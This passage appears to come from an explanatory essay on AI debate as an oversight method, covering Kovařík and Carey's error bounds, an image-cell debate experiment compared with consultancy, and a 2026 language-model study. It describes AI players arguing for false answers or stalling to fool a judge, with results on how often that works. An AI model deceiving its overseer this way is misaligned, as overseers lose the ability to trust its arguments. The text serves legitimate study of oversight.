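With three statements each, the judge is confidently wrong, although every statement was true and both debaters argued as well as possible. One warning sign is that after the third round the false side has nothing relevant left to say, while the true side keeps producing equally strong reasons. Kovařík and Carey give a formula based on this. If debaters present their strongest evidence first, nothing a debater has left unsaid can be stronger than their last statement, so the judge can calculate how far the missing evidence could move the verdict. The calculation requires knowing roughly how many relevant facts there are.

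Short debates are more accurate when the importance of the facts falls off quickly. Kovařík and Carey considered a version in which each statement reveals one binary digit of one feature. The first feature can account for at most half of the possible variation in the answer, the second for at most a quarter, and so on. If the answer can vary by at most *L*, the error after *N* rounds is at most *L*/2<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* is √*N* rounded down. That is about 3% of *L* after 25 rounds and about 0.1% after 100.

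#### What the model leaves out

Much of the pessimism in this model's conclusions comes from letting debaters reveal facts but not make general claims. If Alice could claim that all ten beams are sound, Bob would have to name one that isn't, and the debate would end in one round. If she could state how many of the first five switches are up and how many of the last five, Bob could dispute one of the counts, and they could split that half again, as with the primes. Four halvings would settle the lamp, and ten would settle 1,024 switches. The liar who stalls would also do badly under the 2018 rules, because a debater that loses its chosen line of argument loses the debate.

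Kovařík and Carey acknowledged this limitation, writing that commitments and high-level claims "seem critical for the success of debate", and proposed adding them to the model. Such claims help less with the 20 weak reasons. Alice could state the reasons' combined weight and let Bob dispute half of them, but the weights would be her own estimates, so Bob could again look for the one she had most overstated.

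### The digit experiment with a consultant added

Irving and colleagues compared their digit debate only with random pixels. Researchers have since rerun the experiment with the comparison that later became standard, in which a single consultant chooses the evidence. They divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four. The images were handwritten digits, clothing, and photographs of objects and animals, each in its original version and in one altered so that simple statistical methods could not tell the categories apart.

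On these images, true answers do have short arguments. The judge, a small neural network, recognised 60.6% of the original digits from four random cells. From the four most helpful cells it recognised 99.2%, the same accuracy as a network that saw the whole image. The experiment therefore tested whether a debate would find the short argument.

The researchers first used a judge trained only on random cells, and varied how hard the other players searched for cells that would convince it. The harder the consultant searched, the less often it argued for the true answer, with a drop of 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points depending on the images. Accuracy in debate hardly changed, and at full search strength it was 4.8 to 22.9 points higher than with a consultant.

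A much simpler method, with no debaters, did nearly as well as debate. The researchers averaged the judge's opinion over all possible sets of four cells, and debate never beat this by more than 2.9 points. They concluded that the opponent mainly stopped the first player from finding rare sets of cells that fooled the judge. It did little to help the judge recognise good arguments, which it should do if the complexity-theory argument holds.

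They then told the judge which answer each player was defending and trained it on the actual debates or consultations, so it could learn how players choose their evidence. The table shows how often the first player defended the true answer. The ranges cover three scoring rules.

| Format | Handwritten digits | Altered clothing images |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant reveals all four cells | 94.4% | 75.5% |
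| Debate, each side reveals two cells at once | 93.4–94.1% | 75.4–76.2% |
| Debate, the sides alternate single cells | 88.3–88.9% | 65.5–67.5% |

A trained judge gained essentially nothing from the opponent. The longer exchange was worse than the shorter one, and the researchers found no clear explanation for this. The judge mostly learned to believe the first player, but stayed alert enough that lying did not help. When so little evidence is allowed, an opponent also has a drawback, because half of the cells go to the side trying to hide the answer.

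The rerun also partly answered Wei Dai's question about what debaters do when they agree. Under one rule, the second player also had to name an answer before the cells were revealed. It often named the same answer as the first player, and then neither had a reason to show useful evidence. The judge's accuracy from the cells alone fell to about 58%, close to the result with random cells, although the first player still chose the right answer about nine times out of ten. The researchers suggest that the second player should name its answer only at the end.

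The findings are mixed. *my personal research agenda version 1* describes another digit experiment, in which debate reached about 95% and consultancy about 90%. The rerun's designers also caution that experiments with pictures may not show debate's main benefit. A judge with unlimited computing power who saw only four cells would work out the best arguments unaided, so the debaters' reasoning would add nothing. Debate should help more when the judge has all the evidence but can't do enough thinking.

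Tests on language models give that idea some support. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In those tasks, though, a critic can usually point to one wrong line or step. The results do not show how debate would handle a conclusion that rests on 20 weak reasons, or a program whose merit lies in its design.
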